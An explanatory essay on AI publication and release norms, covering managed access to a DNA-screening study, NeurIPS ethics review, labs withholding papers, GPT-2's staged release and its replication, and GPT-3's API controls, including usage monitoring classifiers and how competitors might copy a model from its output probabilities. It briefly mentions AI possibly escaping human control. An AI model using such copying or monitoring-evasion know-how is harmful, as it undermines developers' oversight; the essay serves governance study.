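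The researchers still had to decide how much to publish. Eric Horvitz, who led the project, recalls in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that some advisers wanted full transparency so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while some urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version, which according to The Tech (2025) was too vague for readers to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because he regarded replication by bad actors as "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid".

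The journal's objection was reasonable. Merton's organised scepticism depends on colleagues being able to check a result, and a journal that accepts safety as an excuse for vagueness will sooner or later print something false. The solution was to publish the paper and entrust the sensitive data and methods to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that sorts the material into levels of access and decides person by person how much to share. Horvitz endowed the group for this work, and The Tech reports that *Science* had never used such a system.

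This arrangement provides an organisation with the time and money to vet applicants, which the influenza board lacked in 2012. Scientists who want to check the findings now need a third party's permission, which is a drawback, though a smaller one than having no access at all. It is hard to establish whether the arrangement stops misuse, because nobody can observe what a rejected applicant would have done with access.

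The repair will not last indefinitely either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports the researchers' warning that progress in protein design will soon require stronger screening. It adds that laboratories with their own DNA-making machines may bypass the companies' checks altogether. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies tiered access to the tools themselves, according to the risk each one poses.

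### Ethics review at NeurIPS

AI conferences began to address the problem after public criticism. In 2019 NeurIPS accepted a paper on generating an image of a person's face from a recording of their voice. An AI ethics researcher attacked it on Twitter as transphobic, and others asked why nobody had considered the harm before accepting it. The organisers told their successors to deal with the issue, and the successors also took up a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues that peer reviewers should make authors discuss the bad effects of their work as well as the good ones.

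From 2020, the conference required authors to add a statement of broader impact and allowed reviewers to refer papers to ethics specialists. The statements averaged about seven sentences. That year the specialists examined 13 papers, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted roughly 1,900 papers overall. In 2021 the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes. It rejected one on ethical grounds and nearly 7,000 for ordinary academic reasons.

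The changes were mostly to the wording. One of the eight papers described a way of identifying people by how they play chess, and implied that the method would also work on other behaviour, such as how they write, which could expose anonymous authors. The programme chairs asked for more discussion of the danger. The authors left the method unchanged and added a section arguing that research on a harmless game helps everyone to understand the risk. In another case, an ethics reviewer complained that a paper on steering text generators was too optimistic about preventing abuse, which the reviewer called an "extremely complex socio-technical problem". The authors added that phrase, and NeurIPS accepted the paper.

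Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers and concludes that the process governs how researchers write about risk more than it governs the risk itself. The 2021 organisers called the process educational and said they did not want to police submissions, so it is a little unfair to judge it as a failed attempt to filter submissions. It may have taught thousands of researchers to think ahead, but Shevlane did not try to measure this.

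But the process has weaknesses even as education. Authors want their papers accepted, and a reviewer may dislike an honest statement about a controversial danger. An academic told Shevlane that people therefore wrote about safe subjects such as climate change, whether or not they had thought about them. Several interviewees also suspected that company lawyers and press officers checked statements before submission.

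A paper submitted to another conference, ICLR 2022, originally included a more candid statement. It said that the work bore on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, and that such systems might escape human control. After a reviewer asked for a discussion of this particular paper's implications, the revised version said instead that the authors could foresee no negative social impact.

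The reviewer had a point, since a single paper on training simulated robots is very unlikely to determine whether people lose control of AI. But reviewing papers one at a time misses danger that builds up across a field, and the effects of a general method may take decades to appear. Backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting a neural network during training, became widely known through a 1986 paper, and no reviewer then could have listed its consequences, which are still unfolding.

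The papers that researchers worried about AI would most like to stop are often the ones that advance AI most and win prizes, so rejecting them would be especially unpopular. NeurIPS, for example, gave the GPT-3 paper a Best Paper award in 2020.

The separate impact statement lasted one year. Since 2021 authors have filled in a checklist instead. In the 2025 version they had to state whether they discussed negative effects on society, and whether they described safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer no if they gave a reason. Papers submitted without the checklist were rejected without review.

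### Laboratories that review their own papers

OpenAI had been much more anxious about the GPT-3 paper than NeurIPS was. Its staff delayed that paper and the 2020 papers on *scaling laws* after discussing their possible effects on the world. The scaling papers measured how a model's performance improves with more computing, data and size. Staff thought these results could make AI training more scientific, and so perhaps safer, but could also persuade governments and companies to buy more computing and race one another. One employee told Shevlane that it was hard to choose between the abstract arguments on either side, though comparing a paper with earlier ones helped somewhat. The employee also acknowledged that the authors had a career interest in publishing.

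OpenAI also tried to avoid attention with GPT-3. It wrote what another employee called "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, and did not announce it on the company's blog. The same employee said that a delay of months "doesn't really count", and the wait was tense because another laboratory could have published first. The product launch soon undid whatever the paper had done to limit attention. By late July 2020, early users of OpenAI's commercial interface were showing online that GPT-3 could write working software, and it became one of the most talked-about AI systems.

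The staff said they feared speeding up AI and would lose a lot if a competitor got there first, so commercial secrecy does not explain this delay well. But this is their own account, and a company that plans to sell a model has other reasons not to publish how to build it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is a clearer example because it had no product to protect. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results private unless its staff saw a specific reason to release them, because it feared that its work might help others build more capable AI. Staff therefore had to justify publication rather than secrecy, much as in nuclear classification, and did not have to forecast the effects of every result. In 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this policy had made limited progress. Outsiders could not tell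 whether secrecy had protected anyone, or whether their criticism would have exposed the research's problems sooner.

At Google DeepMind, the motive seems to be largely commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the laboratory had tightened its review of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now wait six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory now publishing the transformer papers, which introduced the design behind most current language models.

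The choice of papers to withhold is better evidence of motive than the length of the embargo, since a six-month wait could serve either safety or profit. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly. It is hard to think of a safety reason for this, since people who rely on a model are safer if they know its faults. DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, because a security researcher would also keep such findings private for a while to give OpenAI time to fix them.

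According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the report, DeepMind argued in its defence that researchers waste less effort because they learn earlier which work they can publish. The company also pointed out that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, but both claims could be true even if it withheld its most valuable papers.

Google has meanwhile released products before the documents that describe their risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports a complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as a public preview three weeks before publishing a six-page summary of the model. The lawmakers said the summary lacked real detail about outside testing. If caution were the main reason for DeepMind's slower publishing, one would expect similar caution with products.

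A laboratory can also publish less by changing what its scientists work on, and no publication rule can recover the papers they don't write as a result. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* found that most of the scientists who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, had moved to other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

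### When reviewers suppress criticism

Anyone who can block a dangerous paper can also block an embarrassing one. The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2020, when Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She had written it with colleagues inside and outside the company, and it described the harms of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from text. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her.

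Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* too late for proper review and had ignored work on reducing the harms it described. Reviewers may legitimately raise such objections to a paper's quality. But Reuters reported the same month that Google had added a special review for sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. The paper appeared in 2021, and readers could then judge Dean's complaints for themselves. Google had no authority over the co-authors at the University of Washington, but a paper written entirely by Google staff might never have been published.

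Several proposals would make this kind of abuse harder. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends outside panels of experts and a record of papers rejected for risk, including details such as each paper's subject and its authors' institutions. The record would show whether reviewers had rejected an unusual number of papers critical of their employer. It would need to describe a dangerous paper without revealing the dangerous information, but a sentence or two would often be enough.

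The Partnership on AI suggests a shared pool of advisers, including social scientists and representatives of affected communities. The advisers would sign non-disclosure agreements, to reassure companies that their work will not reach competitors. These agreements are sensible for hazardous details, but they could also prevent an adviser from revealing that a company had suppressed criticism. The organisation itself lists a related risk, that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

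In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider a standing board that could oversee both publications and model releases. It would reduce risk more if its decisions were binding and its members had enough expertise and resources. It could also receive complaints from employees who fear for their jobs, which might have mattered in the Google dispute. The record of such boards is mixed. Google closed an outside advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests about some members. Nine of the 11 members of a board at the Taser maker Axon resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

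An outside board therefore needs some power that the company cannot withdraw when the two disagree. A narrower rule would also help, requiring reviewers who cite safety to tell somebody outside the company which part of a paper is hazardous. They could still withhold a dangerous method, but would find it hard to justify withholding a table in which a competitor's model scores higher.

### Why ideas are harder to control than models

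Redaction worked for the DNA-screening paper because only the details were dangerous. Readers could learn that the software had missed altered proteins, and that the companies had improved it, without learning how to produce the proteins. The influenza board hoped to separate the findings from the details in the same way. In the scaling papers, the finding itself was sensitive, and removing it would not have left a paper worth publishing. Szilard had the same difficulty, since his group's main result was that a chain reaction looked possible.

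Connor Leahy, who helped lead an effort to build an open version of GPT-3, told Shevlane that almost all of the model's harm was done when the paper appeared. He compared it to the atomic bomb, whose only secret, according to an old saying, was that it could be built. Both claims are surely exaggerated. Leahy's own group understood the idea but still spent much of the next two years looking for enough computing power. By February 2022 it had released a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Wealthier groups moved faster, and by the end of 2021 Huawei and a South Korean company, among others, had built similar models.

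A laboratory can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but it can't stop readers from misusing an idea it has published. Even before publication, an idea is harder to guard than a model file, because employees remember it when they change jobs and other researchers may reach it independently. OpenAI could therefore choose which uses of GPT-3 to permit, but it had little control over the scaling results beyond choosing when to publish them.

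## Staged release: weaker versions first

A laboratory that releases a weak version of a model can see how people use it before deciding whether to release a stronger one. This gives it a kind of evidence that the reviewer of an unpublished paper lacks. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019. Its staff publicly explained most of their decisions, and Shevlane later interviewed people who helped the plan and people who disrupted it. These accounts make it possible to check how well the evidence from each stage supported moving to the next.

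### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale. OpenAI trained four versions of it on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given the first two sentences of a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, this version continued the story for several paragraphs, with a made-up biologist from the University of La Paz explaining the find. Users often needed several attempts to get output that good.

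OpenAI's staff experimented with the model throughout 2018. One senior employee told Shevlane that people had urged him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. A month or two later, he was using it in an airport to write fake news about Brexit and was alarmed at how much it had improved. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related design and listed long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and wanted to raise the subject of misuse first.

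They also wanted to set an example. The same employee called the decision partly symbolic, because he thought the field would need different habits within a few years and had to start practising them. OpenAI was therefore testing a procedure as well as a model, and this affected how it behaved at the end.

### Four releases in nine months

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, give this timetable:

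| 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

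In February OpenAI withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It promised only to discuss the policy again in six months, and did not call it a staged release until May. By August OpenAI expected to release the largest version within a few months, but said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a discovery by one of its research partners, could change this.

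Four partners studied GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for prejudices in the model's output. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning.

Under the template contract, partners could use OpenAI's model only for an approved project and had to report on their progress every four weeks. They also had to submit each manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

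Meanwhile, OpenAI watched for misuse. Its staff divided possible attackers into three types: amateurs; people with enough programming skill to build something like a spam tool; and well-funded groups, such as those backed by states. They then monitored public websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns.

### The evidence for releasing more

The monitoring found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. The discussion had died down by the May release, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attribute most of the early interest to press coverage of GPT-2.

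This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but very weak evidence about states and organised criminals, who don't. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe such groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. In April, a member of its policy team had alarmed a colleague by pointing out how little research they had to base any decision on.

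In an early Cornell study available by August, 72 per cent of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

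A later Cornell experiment compared the versions without human selection of the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about North Korea. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, and 200 people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to release the largest version, since it apparently added little to what people could already download.

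That inference is sound for someone who publishes whatever the model produces, but less safe for someone who generates 50 stories and uses the best, because the largest version's improvement was mainly among the highest-rated stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave their story a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. The Cornell researchers also expected the difference in averages to become significant in a larger survey, and every story was on the same subject.

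OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 per cent of the time on text from the largest version. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose a website runs the detector on a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector errs equally often on both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people.

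The Middlebury researchers found that misuse was feasible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda that was mostly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged texts from one network of accounts would be good grounds for suspicion.

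By November, OpenAI knew that GPT-2 could write propaganda, that readers often believed it and that software could not reliably catch it. The reasons for release were the lack of visible misuse, the beneficial uses people had found (such as correcting grammar and completing computer code) and the small step up from the previous version. Other groups had also already released similar models, and the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that this had contributed to the decision. In public, OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule, even though larger models were now available, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

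### What a weaker model can show about a stronger one

Staged release reversed the traditional order, because OpenAI based its decision to release each new version partly on the effects of the previous one. OpenAI also took on work that others used to do, such as monitoring forums and commissioning social science. Academic researchers lost their usual priority and, apart from the four partners, had to wait until OpenAI thought the model safe for the general public.

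The weak point in this arrangement is using a smaller version's record to judge whether a larger one is safe to release. OpenAI held back the larger versions because they could do things that the smaller ones could not, and a smaller version's record is least informative about those abilities. Suppose a spammer makes money only if at least one message in ten is usable. Spammers won't use a small model that produces one usable message in 25, so its record will show no spam whether or not releasing a larger model that produces one in five would lead to a great deal of it.

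Good and bad news therefore deserve different weight. If people misuse the small version, the laboratory has a strong reason to withhold the large one, which can presumably do the same things better. If nobody misuses it, the laboratory has learned much less. A clean record is more useful on questions that depend little on the model's ability, such as which groups take an interest and how quickly hobbyists build tools around it. (They soon built bots for using GPT-2 on Reddit and Discord, two popular places for online discussion.)

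In OpenAI's own detection research, detectors trained on the larger versions' writing also recognised the smaller versions' writing, but detectors trained on the smaller versions did worse on the larger ones. A defence prepared using only the public model could therefore have failed at the next release. OpenAI reduced this problem in May by publishing sample outputs from all four versions, so that people could train detectors on text from models they did not have.

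The Cornell experiment also tested the largest version directly, before its release. Much of the best evidence about that version therefore came from restricted access, and would have been available even if the smaller ones had never been made public. But such tests only measure what a model can do, and a laboratory has to let strangers use the model to learn what they will choose to do with it.

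Time also complicates the comparison. OpenAI left about three months between releases, but its staff thought people would be slow to build GPT-2 into a working spam or propaganda operation. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A released model can also become more capable after the laboratory has assessed it. Between February and November 2019, other researchers invented a better way to choose each next word from a language model's predictions, and anyone could apply it to the versions of GPT-2 already released.

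OpenAI also used staged release for CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions. The company's staff thought of CLIP as a tool for classifying images and worried about surveillance, but users paired it with image generators and used it to steer the output towards a written description, such as a portrait of Barack Obama in the style of van Gogh. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that this use had not been high on their list of concerns, and that it then influenced their thinking about later decisions.

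This supports staged release, since OpenAI learned from the public about a use it had failed to predict. But it found out because people were already using CLIP this way, and free tools soon made it easy for everybody. If the use had been seriously harmful, withholding a stronger CLIP would have limited the growth of that use but not ended it.

A wider range of early users might find such surprises sooner. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. The board would also protect researchers who fear that a developer will end their access for publishing unflattering results. That fear would have been understandable under OpenAI's contract, which either side could end with 30 days' notice.

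### Other groups and their own versions

Many groups could upset OpenAI's schedule by releasing an equivalent model. The methods were mostly public, and estimates of the training cost ranged from less than $10,000 to $250,000. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

The first challenge came from Grover, a fake-news generator that University of Washington researchers built with the Allen Institute for AI. The project took about two months and ended in late May. Grover was better suited to propaganda than GPT-2 because users could specify an article's headline and the website it should appear to come from. In tests, people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The researchers withheld the largest version from the public, as OpenAI had done. But they published the training code, and Rowan Zellers, who led the work, sent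 the full model to researchers who emailed him, checking their identities with a Google search.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had spent around 200 hours on the project, using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him for free. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and admitted that the secrecy had made the project more attractive. He later helped build an open version of GPT-3.

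OpenAI's head of policy called Leahy and explained how propagandists might use the model. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards releasing it. He changed his mind after speaking to a researcher at MIRI, who thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm but argued that AI laboratories needed to get used to taking their time before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the habit, and he kept the model private. It turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, so withholding it probably protected nobody directly.

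On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published one. By the usual measures, their model was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version and better than the second largest. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, mostly on later attempts that were no better than their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train such a model for less than $10,000.

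Google's generosity was commercially motivated, because it wanted researchers to write papers using its specialised chips and GPT-2 was good advertising for them. Its competitor NVIDIA published code for training an even larger model on NVIDIA chips, though it kept that model's weights private. Companies that sell computing power gain when more people train large models, even if the original model's developer would prefer that they didn't.

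Salesforce then released CTRL in September. At 1.6 billion parameters, it was slightly larger than GPT-2, and it was easier to direct. For example, a user could ask for text in the style of an online forum about conspiracy theories. CTRL therefore lacked much of the clumsiness that had led some critics to call GPT-2 harmless. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hate with the model, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. It also said it had consulted the Partnership on AI, though that organisation's staff had only supplied a list of questions and made no recommendation. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

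The CTRL researchers argued that the laboratory that trains a model is the wrong place to control it, because users can adapt the model so cheaply afterwards. They put the cost of fine-tuning a comparable model for a new task at about $3. One of OpenAI's policy staff agreed that training costs far more than anything done afterwards, but concluded that the laboratory therefore gives up its only chance to influence how people use the model when it puts the weights online. The second argument seems stronger, since a laboratory has little reason to give up control just because users can easily change the model later.

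Many groups cooperated. Hugging Face, a company known for supporting open software, and the Israeli company AI21 both matched OpenAI's schedule. AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated but respected colleagues who had considered it carefully. Shevlane estimates that the effort kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months.

Later developers have had less time. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers, and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, somebody leaked them after 12 days.

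### Why refusing researchers can shorten the delay

Two of these projects began partly because OpenAI had turned researchers away or offered them too little. Zellers's group wanted to study how attackers might use GPT-2. OpenAI offered them one of the middle-sized versions through a demonstration page, without the weights or any way to change how the model chose its words. OpenAI's simple method of choosing words made the text unusually easy to detect, and a real attacker would use a better one. The group decided it could not do the research on those terms and built Grover instead. Gokaslan and Cohen also wanted to study GPT-2, and trained their own version after failing to get access.

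OpenAI had limited access to slow the spread of the model, so this side effect worked against its aim. Neither project proves that wider access would have prevented replication, because both groups had free computing and could expect attention for their work, and Leahy was not asking for access. But a laboratory that lets serious researchers study its model removes one good reason to copy it. However, every extra partner is another possible source of a leak or theft. Solaiman and colleagues also found that negotiating each contract separately took too long, and suggested vetting researchers once for several models.

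### The unilateralist's curse

A delay becomes harder to maintain as the number of capable groups grows, even if each is careful. Suppose that 20 groups can build a model and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing it. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 64 per cent. With five groups, that chance is about 23 per cent. To reduce the overall risk to 5 per cent with 20 groups, each group's chance of releasing the model would have to fall to about 1 in 390.

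Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It can apply even when nobody is malicious or reckless. Each group estimates the harm that release would do, some estimates are too low, and the group with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead. The result then depends on the most optimistic group, even if all the others judged correctly. OpenAI also acted unilaterally when it withheld GPT-2, but unlike a release, that decision could be reversed within months by any capable group.

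The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently, but in 2019 they did not. AI21 and Hugging Face followed OpenAI's example, and one conversation changed Leahy's mind. If all 20 groups copied one leader, the chance of any release would be that leader's 5 per cent. If the groups instead competed to fill a gap, so that exactly one always released the model and each was equally likely to do so, a release would be certain even though each group's chance was still 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance for each group is therefore consistent with an overall risk anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent.

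The 5 per cent is not fixed either. Secrecy made GPT-2 more tempting to Leahy, and Google's free computing made it more likely that several groups would release models at once. After the first release, others had less reason to wait. Grover's researchers published their largest model in September and explained that similar ones were already available. A laboratory planning a staged release can therefore somewhat influence the odds. It can choose a model that few others can afford to build, and it can talk to other groups early, though OpenAI found this difficult because laboratories rarely discuss unpublished work.

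### Critics and defenders

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising itself. It had shown the full model to a few journalists before other scientists could examine it, and one resulting story carried a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed general dangers without rigorously assessing them. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly avoid this suspicion, because when it calls a new ability dangerous it also claims credit for it. Progress in the field comes in small steps, and GPT-2 had beaten the previous best result on one standard test by so little that a researcher joked about it.

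OpenAI could have been right about the danger and still have enjoyed the publicity, so the complaint does not show that GPT-2 was safe to release. But a voluntary delay depends on other groups' trust, and Leahy's first reaction suggests that OpenAI lost some of that trust in February.

The low cost of replication is a more serious objection. Jeremy Howard had helped develop the techniques behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that an organisation could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after some trial and error. He thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government trying to influence an election, for which $100,000 is a trivial sum. The delay would mostly stop people with less money, including many who might help with defence. Solaiman and colleagues similarly concluded that staged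 release, their own policy, mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skill and resources.

Howard nevertheless saw some value in the delay. Security researchers use the term "zero-day" for a flaw that becomes public before anyone has had time to prepare, and he was reluctant to accept AI releases that gave people no warning. He ended undecided, because releasing the model would make the misuse happen sooner, while withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

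Zellers was more certain that withholding was the greater danger, because he believed that a fake-news generator was also the best tool for detecting fake news. OpenAI's later experiments partly contradict this. RoBERTa, a language model poorly suited to writing text, detected GPT-2's output better than a version of GPT-2 of the same size did. Training such a detector requires many samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published, but not GPT-2 itself. A laboratory can therefore help with at least this kind of defence without giving everyone the generator. Researchers who wanted to study the model's biases, or how an attacker might alter it, had a stronger case for access to the full version.

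Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that publicity is the best protection against deceptive technology. He thought Photoshop had done little damage because everybody knows that people can fake photographs. The Cornell results give some reason to doubt this. Many readers noticed errors in GPT-2's stories but explained them away because the story as a whole sounded plausible. People may become more sceptical with experience, and Zhang allowed that a short delay could help them adjust, but he wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. EFF made the related point that OpenAI had compared its policy to the disclosure of software flaws, but in February gave no date for full publication.

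A fixed release date would have answered the charge of hoarding, but it would also have weakened the control, since a laboratory that must publish on a certain day cannot respond to what it sees in the meantime. OpenAI could instead have promised to make its next decision on a set date and to publish its reasons whatever the outcome. It would have stayed free to respond to new evidence, and outsiders could have held it to that promise.

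OpenAI's defenders tended to care more about the precedent than about GPT-2. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reported that people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision even though the model was not especially risky. They thought the field should work out how to handle dangerous research before such research became common. This is a sensible reason to practise on a mild case, though researchers have to accept a real delay.

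### What one mild case can show

By November 2019 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, even though people had been able to download comparable models since August. That is some evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, at least among the people it could observe, but it is not evidence that the delay worked. If the largest version would have done little harm in February, then holding it back prevented little harm, and OpenAI would have seen little misuse with or without the precautions.

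The case is better evidence about whether such a delay is possible. A laboratory with no legal power over its competitors persuaded several of them to wait, and gained a few months even though a graduate student could reproduce the model. The delay might have been longer if the model had been more expensive, or shorter if it had been more valuable, since other companies would have had more to gain by releasing theirs.

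The case also did not test the most important part of the procedure. The argument for releasing models in stages is that a laboratory will stop if an early version causes trouble. OpenAI never saw enough trouble to face that choice. By the time it decided whether to release the largest version, Salesforce's model was already online, so stopping would have achieved very little.

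## Access without a copy: interfaces and vetted users

OpenAI could not take back a version of GPT-2 once it had put that version online. It kept GPT-3's weights private and, from June 2020, offered access through an API.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and divided its controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or keep the text and turn away customers who plan to offer diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. A developer needs both kinds, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model on the medical text that the developer removed.

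### From application to withdrawal

People needed a log-in to use GPT-3, and at first they had to join a waiting list. They could type requests into a web page or send them from their own software through the API. OpenAI mainly expected other companies to build products on the model, and it wrote detailed rules for those products. It prohibited products that posted on social media, were used for political campaigns, or interacted with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks. It also refused products that were too open-ended. An application that passed every request straight to GPT-3 would have let its users do what the other rules prohibited.

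Developers had to get OpenAI's approval before launching a product. Staff checked the product against the rules and sometimes asked for changes, such as making users log in. They also offered developers a tool that flagged offensive output, because they thought most developers were "well-intentioned but lazy", as one employee put it, and would use a safety feature if it was easy to add.

After the launch, staff could ask for test accounts and try to misuse the product. By March 2021 GPT-3 was generating about 4.5 billion words a day, too many for anyone to read, so OpenAI built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to look for particular kinds of misuse. One of these classifiers picked out political writing.

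OpenAI also had to guard against copying, since a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers. This works better if the answers include the probability of each possible next word. By default, GPT-3's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely words, and OpenAI capped how much each customer could use the model. One employee thought that only a very large customer could steal the model this way.

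The best-known test of this procedure came in April 2021 and involved AI Dungeon, an online adventure game in which GPT-3 continued a story the player had begun. OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players were using the game to write sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter, and they did. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". An OpenAI employee said the company had been ahead on political content but was somewhat surprised by this use.

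### Handing over information and lending a tool

Model weights are information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, they are also a tool that can write an essay or sort posts by topic. A laboratory that publishes the weights gives people both. Shevlane compares an interface to a keycard, which opens certain rooms of a building and stops working when the owner cancels it.

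A laboratory can try to control a model by sharing only part of the information. The DNA-screening researchers did this successfully with their paper, but Shevlane argues that it seldom works for software. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers feared that it would say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could find a substitute online and get the whole chatbot, but without one they could not use it at all. Withholding part of the model could not prevent bad uses while allowing good ones, because no part produced only offensive remarks.

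Staged release also limits harmless uses along with harmful ones. OpenAI could only choose which size of GPT-2 to publish, and a smaller model is worse at almost everything, including both poetry and propaganda. With GPT-3, it could offer the largest model immediately through an API and judge each product built on it separately.

This also changed which risks OpenAI considered. Discussion of GPT-2 was mostly about mass-produced fake text, whereas the rules for GPT-3 covered sorting tweets by political sentiment, extracting personal details from data and writing articles to rank highly in search results. GPT-2 could probably have done many of these things too. The change fits the claim that people attend to the risks they have some means of controlling, but it may also have happened because OpenAI had had another year to think and GPT-3 was more capable.

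The other advantage over staged release is that OpenAI could reverse its decisions. It could permit a kind of product, see what happened and prohibit it later. A publisher can rarely withdraw a file that is already on somebody else's computer. (Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' e-readers, but only because it controlled the software on them.) However, prohibiting a whole category of product would hurt paying customers who had built businesses on it, so a provider will usually prefer to ask for an alteration, as OpenAI did with AI Dungeon.

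Hosting also weakens the CTRL researchers' 2019 argument that the laboratory is the wrong place for control because users can adapt models so easily afterwards. GPT-3's users adapted it by writing instructions or by fine-tuning it on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could see the adaptation.

The same fact affects how far a researcher can plausibly disclaim responsibility for misuse. One language researcher said in an interview that the way to deal with bad uses of a model is to stop them, and that the research community cannot possibly do this. That is true of people who publish weights, but a laboratory that runs the model for every user can stop bad uses. Another researcher described OpenAI's position as "a very strong responsibility".

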